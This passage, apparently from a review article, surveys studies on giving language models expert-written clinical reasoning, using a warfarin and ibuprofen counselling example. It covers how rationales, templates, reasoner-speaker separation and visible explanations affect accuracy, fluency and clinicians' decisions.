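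Among 853 people in the test set, the best model with free-form rationales raised 86 false alarms, compared with 26 for the best prediction-only model. A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales highly for logic, medical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record, so poor rationales were not the cause. The problem is that a good explanation of one patient's dementia may not distinguish that patient from others. For example, high BMI and smoking are reasonable to mention, but many people with both never develop dementia.

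The order of the rationale and the prediction also mattered. When Su and colleagues trained models to give the prediction first and the same rationale afterwards, the AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.814 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.676 to 0.788 for Qwen3 8B. They suggest that this order works better because the rationales were written with the outcome already known. A model that gives the rationale first has to imitate such an explanation before it has made a prediction, then base its prediction on the imitation.

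Su and colleagues also ran a test without training, which is much closer to thought injection because it leaves the model itself unchanged. They put five worked examples with rationales in the prompt, and the average AUC rose to 0.648, from 0.552 when the model answered directly and 0.563 when it was asked to reason step by step. Rationales that did harm as training material therefore seem to have helped as examples. But they did not test examples without rationales, so the histories and outcomes in the examples may account for some of the gain.

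### What carries over to a supplied chain

A reasoning chain written by a pharmacist should avoid some of these losses, because the model doesn't have to produce the reasoning itself. It has fewer chances to drift towards arthritis, or to write something that resembles an explanation when it can't answer the question. The pharmacist can also check beforehand that every concept in the chain fits the patient's record.

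However, the added text is still in the prompt, and it may still not fit the task. Suppose the patient asks only for her latest INR, which was 3.4 yesterday. The chain about ibuprofen contains last week's 2.4, so the prompt now has two INR values, whereas the record alone would have given one clear answer. For extraction, the pharmacist would do better to supply only a short rule, such as "report the most recent result and its date".

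The dementia result also suggests that written reasoning may not help when a question asks for a probability. A chain works well for the ibuprofen question because its reasons are enough to make the decision. If the patient instead asked how likely she was to have a serious bleed in the next five years, a pharmacist's explanation of her risk factors could be sound but not help estimate that probability. A statistical risk calculator would be a better source; PrecAIse likewise relied on a statistical tool for its conversion rate.

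### Models that already reason

For reasoning models, the 95-model study mostly compared thinking alone with thinking plus a written explanation. Adding the explanation usually lowered the score, by 16% for Qwen3 32B in thinking mode.

More recent studies show that the thinking itself doesn't always help. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, which reads images as well as text, and found no consistent benefit from thinking. The largest version scored 0.759 on kidney cases with thinking and 0.983 without it. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) reports that built-in reasoning used many more tokens when writing clinical notes, especially with GPT-5.4, without a corresponding gain in quality. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B did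 best on medical calculations at its lowest reasoning setting, although one might expect more steps to help with calculation.

The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor sign of quality when comparing different models. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning than Gemini 3 Pro but answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly (86.4% versus 90.7%). DeepSeek-R1's errors included circular logic and overthinking.

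Templates now seem to make only a small difference to strong models. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had eight models write second opinions on 190 difficult published cases. Each model played several specialists and then combined their views in a final report. It wrote freely in one version and followed a clinical structure with more detailed guidance on reasoning in the other.

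A judging model scored the reports from 0 to 3. The structure changed the models' average scores by between −0.045 and +0.064, while the best and worst models were about half a point apart. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, from 2.708 to 2.772, but used about twice as many tokens. The plans for tests and treatment showed the clearest benefit, with their average rising from 2.436 to 2.740. That is encouraging for the pharmacist, whose chain is also about what to do rather than the diagnosis. However, the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, one of the eight models compared, and it may have favoured some kinds of report for reasons that doctors wouldn't share.

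A template also may not make a model reason the same way about similar patients. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, turned 750 written diagnoses by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, into diagrams of findings and conclusions. A prompt that made the models challenge each possible diagnosis produced 33% more reasoning that distinguishes between diagnoses. But with that prompt, diagrams for similar cases were no more alike than diagrams for unrelated ones (0.460 on average for both). Patel warns that the method can miss similarities, since it gave only moderately consistent results when applied twice to the same text. Even so, a hospital that tests a template on one warfarin patient can't be sure the model will reason the same way about the next.

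### Whether expert reasoning still adds anything

Weak models have more to gain from an expert than strong ones, but may be unable to use the help. *MedReaMM* (2026) gave models a very small piece of outside knowledge about 180 patients with rare diseases, a line stating that the condition was rare. Claude Sonnet 4 improved the most, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B got worse. The small model also got worse when asked to reason step by step, although this helped most of the standard models.

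*Decisions by Discrimination* (2026) comes closer to supplying a chain of reasoning. One model wrote evidence to help distinguish the answer options, and another model received it with the question. The table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Question set | No help | Its own reasoning | Supplied evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 52.4% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 67.0% |
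| MedBullets | 44.2% | 49.4% | 50.0% | 60.1% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.3% | 14.7% | 14.5% | 18.2% |

The supplied evidence helped about as much as the model's own reasoning, and the two together worked best. Some of the evidence's benefit could have come from hinting at the answer. The test also used a small model from 2024, Llama 3 8B, and evidence written by a program rather than a clinician.

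The expert lists in the study by Lopez and colleagues also helped much stronger models. The share of replies that included the right diagnosis rose by 44.2 percentage points for a Qwen3 model without thinking and by 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro, a leading reasoning model from late 2025, at its high reasoning setting. Some of Gemini's gain may have come from copying. Neither this study nor *Decisions by Discrimination* compared giving a current model a clinician's complete chain of reasoning with giving it the conclusion alone, so the value of the reasoning itself remains unknown.

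The timing of the expert's contribution may matter more as models reason more. In another part of the study, Lopez and colleagues let models commit to a wrong diagnosis and then had a clinician argue for the right one. GPT-5 changed its answer 86.4% of the time with little or no reasoning, but only about a quarter of the time at higher reasoning settings, although it also became much better at resisting wrong arguments. A pharmacist working with such a model should probably supply the chain of reasoning before the model first answers, because it may not accept a correction afterwards.

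## What supplied reasoning does to conversation

A patient reads only the reply, so sound reasoning is of little use to her if the reply is hard to follow. Supplied reasoning could make replies harder to follow, because pharmacists write it in professional language and models tend to continue in the style of their context. Study results conflict on whether this happens, partly because "fluency" means different things in different studies.

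### What "fluency" can mean

*AI Chatbots as Professional Service Agents* (Li, Shi and Chai, 2025) gives unusually full definitions. It scores replies from 1 to 4 on several qualities, including these four.

| Quality | What earns a 4 |
|---|---|
| Fluency | No noticeable problems with grammar, spelling or word choice, and concise, clear sentences |
| Naturalness | A tone close to everyday conversation, with varied sentences |
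| Empathy | An appropriate response to what the person feels |
| Patient-centricity | Practical advice for this patient's situation, in approachable language and without lists |

A reply can do well on one quality and badly on another. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health chatbots, Qwen3-Next-80B failed nearly a third of its conversations on conversational quality. It used so many stock phrases, such as "You've got this", that they buried critical medical guidance. These phrases are grammatical and presumably sound kind, but they don't help a patient who needs to know about bleeding. The weakest open models also gave short, generic answers to complex questions and long answers to simple requests.

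The choice of rater also matters, because a language model or a doctor can judge whether a reply is coherent, but only patients can say whether it reassured them. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), which evaluates AI doctors, scores basic conversational skill separately from how the patient feels during the conversation.

### Two replies from the same chain

Both of the invented replies below use the pharmacist's five steps. The first recites them:

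> 1. Warfarin already slows clotting, and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding because it weakens platelets and can irritate the stomach and gut.
> 2. The INR reflects clotting factors, not platelets, so an INR of 2.4 does not make ibuprofen safe.
> 3. Naproxen, diclofenac and aspirin are not safe substitutes.
> 4. The patient should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees to it. Paracetamol is the alternative, at the lowest effective dose. Taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, for longer than a few days, may slow clotting. The patient should see a pharmacist or doctor if pain persists after three or four days.
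> 5. The patient needs urgent help for blood in urine or stools, unexplained bruising or nosebleeds, coughing up or vomiting blood, or sudden severe headache with confusion.

The second uses the same reasoning to answer her:

> It's best not to take ibuprofen for your knee while you're on warfarin, unless your doctor has agreed to it. Your INR was fine last week, but that test doesn't show the effects of ibuprofen, which weakens the cells that plug a wound and can irritate your stomach. You could therefore bleed more easily even with a normal result. Naproxen, diclofenac and aspirin carry the same risk. Paracetamol is a better choice. It's best to take the lowest dose that helps, and not to take more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days. If your knee still hurts after three or four days, you should speak to your pharmacist or doctor. Warfarin can cause serious bleeding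 by itself, so you need urgent help if you see blood in your urine or stools, have bruises or nosebleeds you can't explain, cough up or vomit blood, or get a sudden bad headache and feel confused.

Both replies are grammatical, so both could score 4 for fluency. The second should score higher for naturalness and patient-centricity, because it opens with the answer and talks about her knee and her test. It is also no less complete, though a model aiming for a conversational tone could easily drop the bleeding signs. *PatientAgentBench* found a similar trade-off. Chatbots with fuller clinical content sometimes sounded less natural, while Gemini 3 Flash had high conversational quality but was only modestly helpful.

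### More correct but less fluent

The clearest report of a loss in fluency is now several years old. Weng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Need Holistically Thought in Medical Conversational QA*, tested a method called Holistically Thought on GPT-3 and two other models. It has three stages:

1. The model writes several different draft replies to the patient. The researchers call this diffused thinking.
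2. It fills in a short medical record, one item at a time, with the main complaint, the history, the diagnosis and a suggestion. They call this focused thinking.
3. It receives the conversation, the drafts and the record, and writes the final reply.

The researchers supplied only the list of record items and the model filled in the rest, so they gave it a reasoning template rather than a clinician's chain of reasoning. Two medical experts rated 300 of GPT-3's replies, 50 for each method on each of three sets of patients' questions.

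| Questions | Method | Fluency | Correctness | Professionalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedDialog (English) | Direct reply | 0.882 | 0.818 | 0.858 |
| MedDialog (English) | Holistically Thought | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.916 |
| COVID (English) | Direct reply | 0.900 | 0.836 | 0.878 |
| COVID (English) | Holistically Thought | 0.862 | 0.902 | 0.938 |
| CMDD (Chinese) | Direct reply | 0.912 | 0.806 | 0.858 |
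| CMDD (Chinese) | Holistically Thought | 0.866 | 0.886 | 0.940 |

Average fluency fell by about 0.04 on all three sets, although Weng and colleagues write that it "is occasionally reduced". Correctness rose by 0.07 to 0.08. They report no test of whether such small differences could be due to chance, and they call fluency a very subjective measure that the rater's personality can affect. The scale is also unclear, because the experts rated replies from 1 to 2 but the averages are all below 1.

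Weng and colleagues suggest that fluency fell because language models tend to copy earlier text when they write longer replies. Their examples make this plausible. For one patient, GPT-3 filled in both the main complaint and the past history by copying her opening words, "i am a 46 year old female". In another case, a draft said "I am sorry to hear that. Let me check your symptoms" twice. The final stage worked from text like this, so it had repetition to copy. The researchers did not test this explanation. They could have done so by comparing replies of equal length or by cleaning up the drafts first.

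A pharmacist's chain should contain less repetition than GPT-3's notes, but copying could still turn it into the first of the two warfarin replies.

### A plan that stays out of sight

Li and colleagues report the opposite result for their system, LAPI, which also gives the model a structure to follow. The structure comes from the Health Belief Model, a theory that people act on health advice according to how threatened they feel and whether they think the action is worth the trouble. The language model first estimates how much of a question concerns the threat and how much concerns the action, then uses the proportions to write a prompt. For the patient with the sore knee, it might assign 70% to the threat of bleeding and 30% to the action of switching to paracetamol.

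The prompt also includes five rules about style, such as explaining technical terms and replying "like a human being" without listing ideas. The model writes five replies and checks which rules each one meets. The system accepts the prompt if at least half the replies meet every rule and the replies are consistent enough. It measures consistency by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of replies that meet the same combination of rules, and *H* must not exceed 0.8. If three replies meet every rule and the other two break the same one, *H* is 0.67 (using natural logarithms) and the system picks one of the three good replies. If the other two break different rules, *H* is 0.95, so the model rewrites the prompt and tries again.

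The researchers tested LAPI on ten patients' questions from an eye hospital, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also added parts of LAPI to an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning, which helps separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the style rules. These are the scores for GPT-4's replies.

| Prompt | Fluency | Naturalness | Empathy | Patient-centricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 4.00 | 3.05 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
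| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.00 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Step-by-step, with the health theory | 4.00 | 3.15 | 2.80 | 3.05 |
| Step-by-step, with the style rules | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.65 | 3.55 |
| Step-by-step, with both | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| LAPI | 4.00 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |

Every prompt received full marks for fluency, so LAPI could not improve it here. The paper's claim of better fluency is based on results from Llama 2, an older and weaker family of models, where LAPI raised scores from between 3.75 and 3.90 to 4.00. The naturalness scores are more informative, since adding the theory to step-by-step reasoning barely changed them, while adding the style rules raised them by 0.65.

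When the researchers removed the theory, GPT-3.5's naturalness score rose from 3.60 to 3.75, but its empathy score fell from 3.50 to 3.30. The 0.15 rise in naturalness is only one and a half points in total over ten questions, so it may mean nothing.

The style rules also resemble the marking scheme. One rule forbids lists, as does the scheme's description of a score of 4 for patient-centricity. The rule on empathy repeats the judge's definition almost word for word. High scores therefore partly show that GPT-4 can follow the instructions it is later graded on. No patient rated the replies, and in this table GPT-4 judged its own.

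### Whether the structure or its display does the harm

The two studies suggest that structured reasoning doesn't have to make a reply stilted, as long as the structure doesn't appear in the reply. Weng and colleagues gave GPT-3 drafts and notes, which it may have copied. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 a structure and told it not to list ideas, and its replies scored well. But GPT-4 is also a much better writer than GPT-3, and the studies used different raters and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

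*Towards conversational assistants for health applications* (2025) provides some further support. The researchers had ChatGPT write conversations about heart failure for patients with the same characteristics, either directly or after writing out its reasoning. Most of the conversations it wrote after reasoning received higher ratings for appropriateness. These ratings don't directly measure naturalness, but the hidden reasoning did no obvious damage to the conversations.

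If displaying the structure is the problem, an instruction might fix it. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of customer-service chatbots, contains a prompt that could be adapted for the pharmacist's reasoning. The prompt gives a model the chatbot's private reasoning and original reply, and tells it to work the relevant details into the reply naturally. The model must keep everything in the original reply, add nothing from outside the reasoning and the reply, and not mention that there was any private reasoning. A pharmacy might prefer to drop the last rule, because a patient may find it reassuring that a pharmacist wrote the reasons.

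In PrecAIse, Orderique and colleagues similarly hoped that an inserted line would produce more natural and varied replies than a fixed template. None of these studies ran a direct test for medicine, which would give a model the same chain of expert reasoning with and without an instruction not to show the steps, then ask patients to rate the replies.

### Keeping the reasoner and the speaker apart

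Another way to keep the structure out of the reply is to use separate models for reasoning and conversation. One model, the speaker, talks to the patient and collects the facts. The other, the reasoner, works out what to recommend and passes its conclusion to the speaker to put into words.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes a system of this kind built on Google's Gemini models. Its Dialogue Agent talks to patients over several visits. When it needs a plan, it calls a slower agent that reads hundreds of pages of clinical guidelines and writes a detailed plan for the Dialogue Agent to consult as it talks. This is thought injection in which a model writes the reasoning, and a pharmacist could take the second agent's place.

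The design also saves time. *The Dialogue That Heals* notes that chatbots respond more slowly when they reason before each question, and that the delay makes communication worse. A chain that a pharmacist wrote in advance for a common situation would cause little delay, but a patient who needs a chain written for her would have to wait for the pharmacist.

*A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (2025) takes the separation further. When a patient asks a medical question before surgery, the system finds an approved answer and repeats it word for word. A small language model handles only small talk. The paper justifies this partly with an earlier experiment in which adding small talk to medical exam questions cut ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy from 66.8% to 56.6%. Repeating approved answers keeps the system from introducing new mistakes into them, but it also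 leaves out details specific to the patient, such as an INR of 2.4.

### When the patient has already made up her mind

In the largest test of separation, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned 1,273 MedQA cases into simulated consultations, with GPT-4o mini playing the patient. In the standard version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the biased version, the patient arrived believing one of the wrong answers and emphasised whatever seemed to support it, but still reported the contrary evidence.

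Each of six models talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose an answer. In the dual system, each model still held the conversation, but the reasoning model o1-mini read the transcript and chose the answer.

| Speaker | Neutral patient, speaker decides | Biased patient, speaker decides | Biased patient, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
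| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |

GPT-3.5 did no better than random guessing with biased patients, and in 81% of its errors it chose the patient's preferred answer. Having o1-mini make the decision recovered most or all of the lost accuracy for every speaker except GPT-4o. Prompts helped much less. The most consistent one, an instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects, raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

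The dual system also brought in a better diagnostician, so these results do not show that separation itself helps. When o1-mini talked to the biased patients itself, it scored 85.1%, almost ten points above the best pair. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the patient's bias persists in the transcript and limits how well o1-mini can use it, especially if a weaker speaker has reinforced the bias. If the patient with the sore knee insists that her INR makes ibuprofen safe and the speaker agrees, a pharmacist who reads the transcript will start from a one-sided account. Sending the pharmacist the patient's record as well would be safer.

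The case for using a separate speaker therefore depends on better conversation or lower cost. Zuo and colleagues expect better conversation because they consider o1-mini poorly suited to fluent dialogue, but they did not measure fluency, naturalness or empathy. The consultations ended with the letter of a multiple-choice option, so no speaker had to explain o1-mini's conclusion to the patient, which is the step that matters most for thought injection. That explanation could be awkward if the speaker had spent three rounds agreeing with her. All of these models are now old, and GPT-4o's result suggests that a strong speaker may gain nothing from a reasoner that is only slightly better.

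### A speaker with a written procedure

A pharmacy system is closer to the warfarin case because people wrote the procedure it follows. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that counsels customers about emergency contraceptive pills. Finnish law requires pharmacies to give this advice. The researchers studied how pharmacists give it and broke the task into 35 goals and sub-goals, such as checking how much time has passed and whether the customer has a condition that rules out a pill.

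Their written procedure states the goal of each step, how to tell whether the step succeeded, what to do if it failed and how dangerous a mistake would be, from 1 to 5. Three agents then divide the work:

1. The Conversationalist talks to the customer and follows the procedure.
2. The Symptom assessor translates the customer's words into the terms used in a database of the pills. Someone who mentions coeliac disease, for example, goes into the category "severe malabsorption disorder".
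3. The Medicine interpreter looks up which pills are safe for a customer with those conditions.

The Conversationalist then tells the customer which pills, if any, she can take. It can word its questions freely and ask for clarification, but the list of safe pills comes from the database. An earlier version without a language model followed fixed conversation paths and was too rigid to be useful.

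Sabel and colleagues report no customer trial or scores, so the prototype shows how such a system can work but not how well. During development, the agent sometimes skipped steps when the conversation departed from the procedure. With the warfarin chain, an agent could leave out the bleeding signs because the patient changed the subject. A program that tracks each step and returns to any the agent missed would be a sensible addition.

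The researchers also explain why common automatic scores would not be enough to evaluate the system. BERTScore, for example, compares the words of a reply with a reference text without considering fluency or factual accuracy. Such scores also mostly judge single replies, whereas a counselling session can go wrong over many turns. The researchers recommend studying people as they use the system.

### Who should see the reasoning

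Hiding the steps may make a reply more natural, but it makes the advice harder to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeing the steps matters to doctors. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and had each diagnose the same 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

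| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than radiologists working alone. It also beat the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes.

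That conclusion holds when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, which led radiologists to accept most wrong diagnoses. The evidence is weaker when it is compared with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists in those two groups followed wrong advice equally often. Part of the advantage may exist because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. After the researchers adjusted for whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer. But when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. GPT-4 made four mistakes in the step-by-step format, so the 30.4% comes from very few cases.

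The radiologists judged all three formats about equally helpful, although one helped them far more than the others. A hospital that asks users which format they prefer may therefore learn little about which one leads to better decisions.

Better explanations can also make mistakes more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on an August 2026 study of chest imaging in which higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones. Expertise gave readers some protection, but patients have less expertise. In a 2026 study described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, people without medical training judged photographs of moles, and explanations improved their accuracy largely because they deferred to the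 AI. Explanations written by language models were especially persuasive.

The patient with the sore knee probably can't check a claim about platelets, so showing her all five steps would do little to protect her from a false claim. She needs the reasons that affect what she does, above all that a normal INR does not make ibuprofen safe. A pharmacist can use the full chain of reasoning. Sabel and colleagues suggest that their system could summarize how it chose a pill, so that an expert at the checkout desk could review the choice before the customer leaves, though they say it is not yet clear what the summary should contain.
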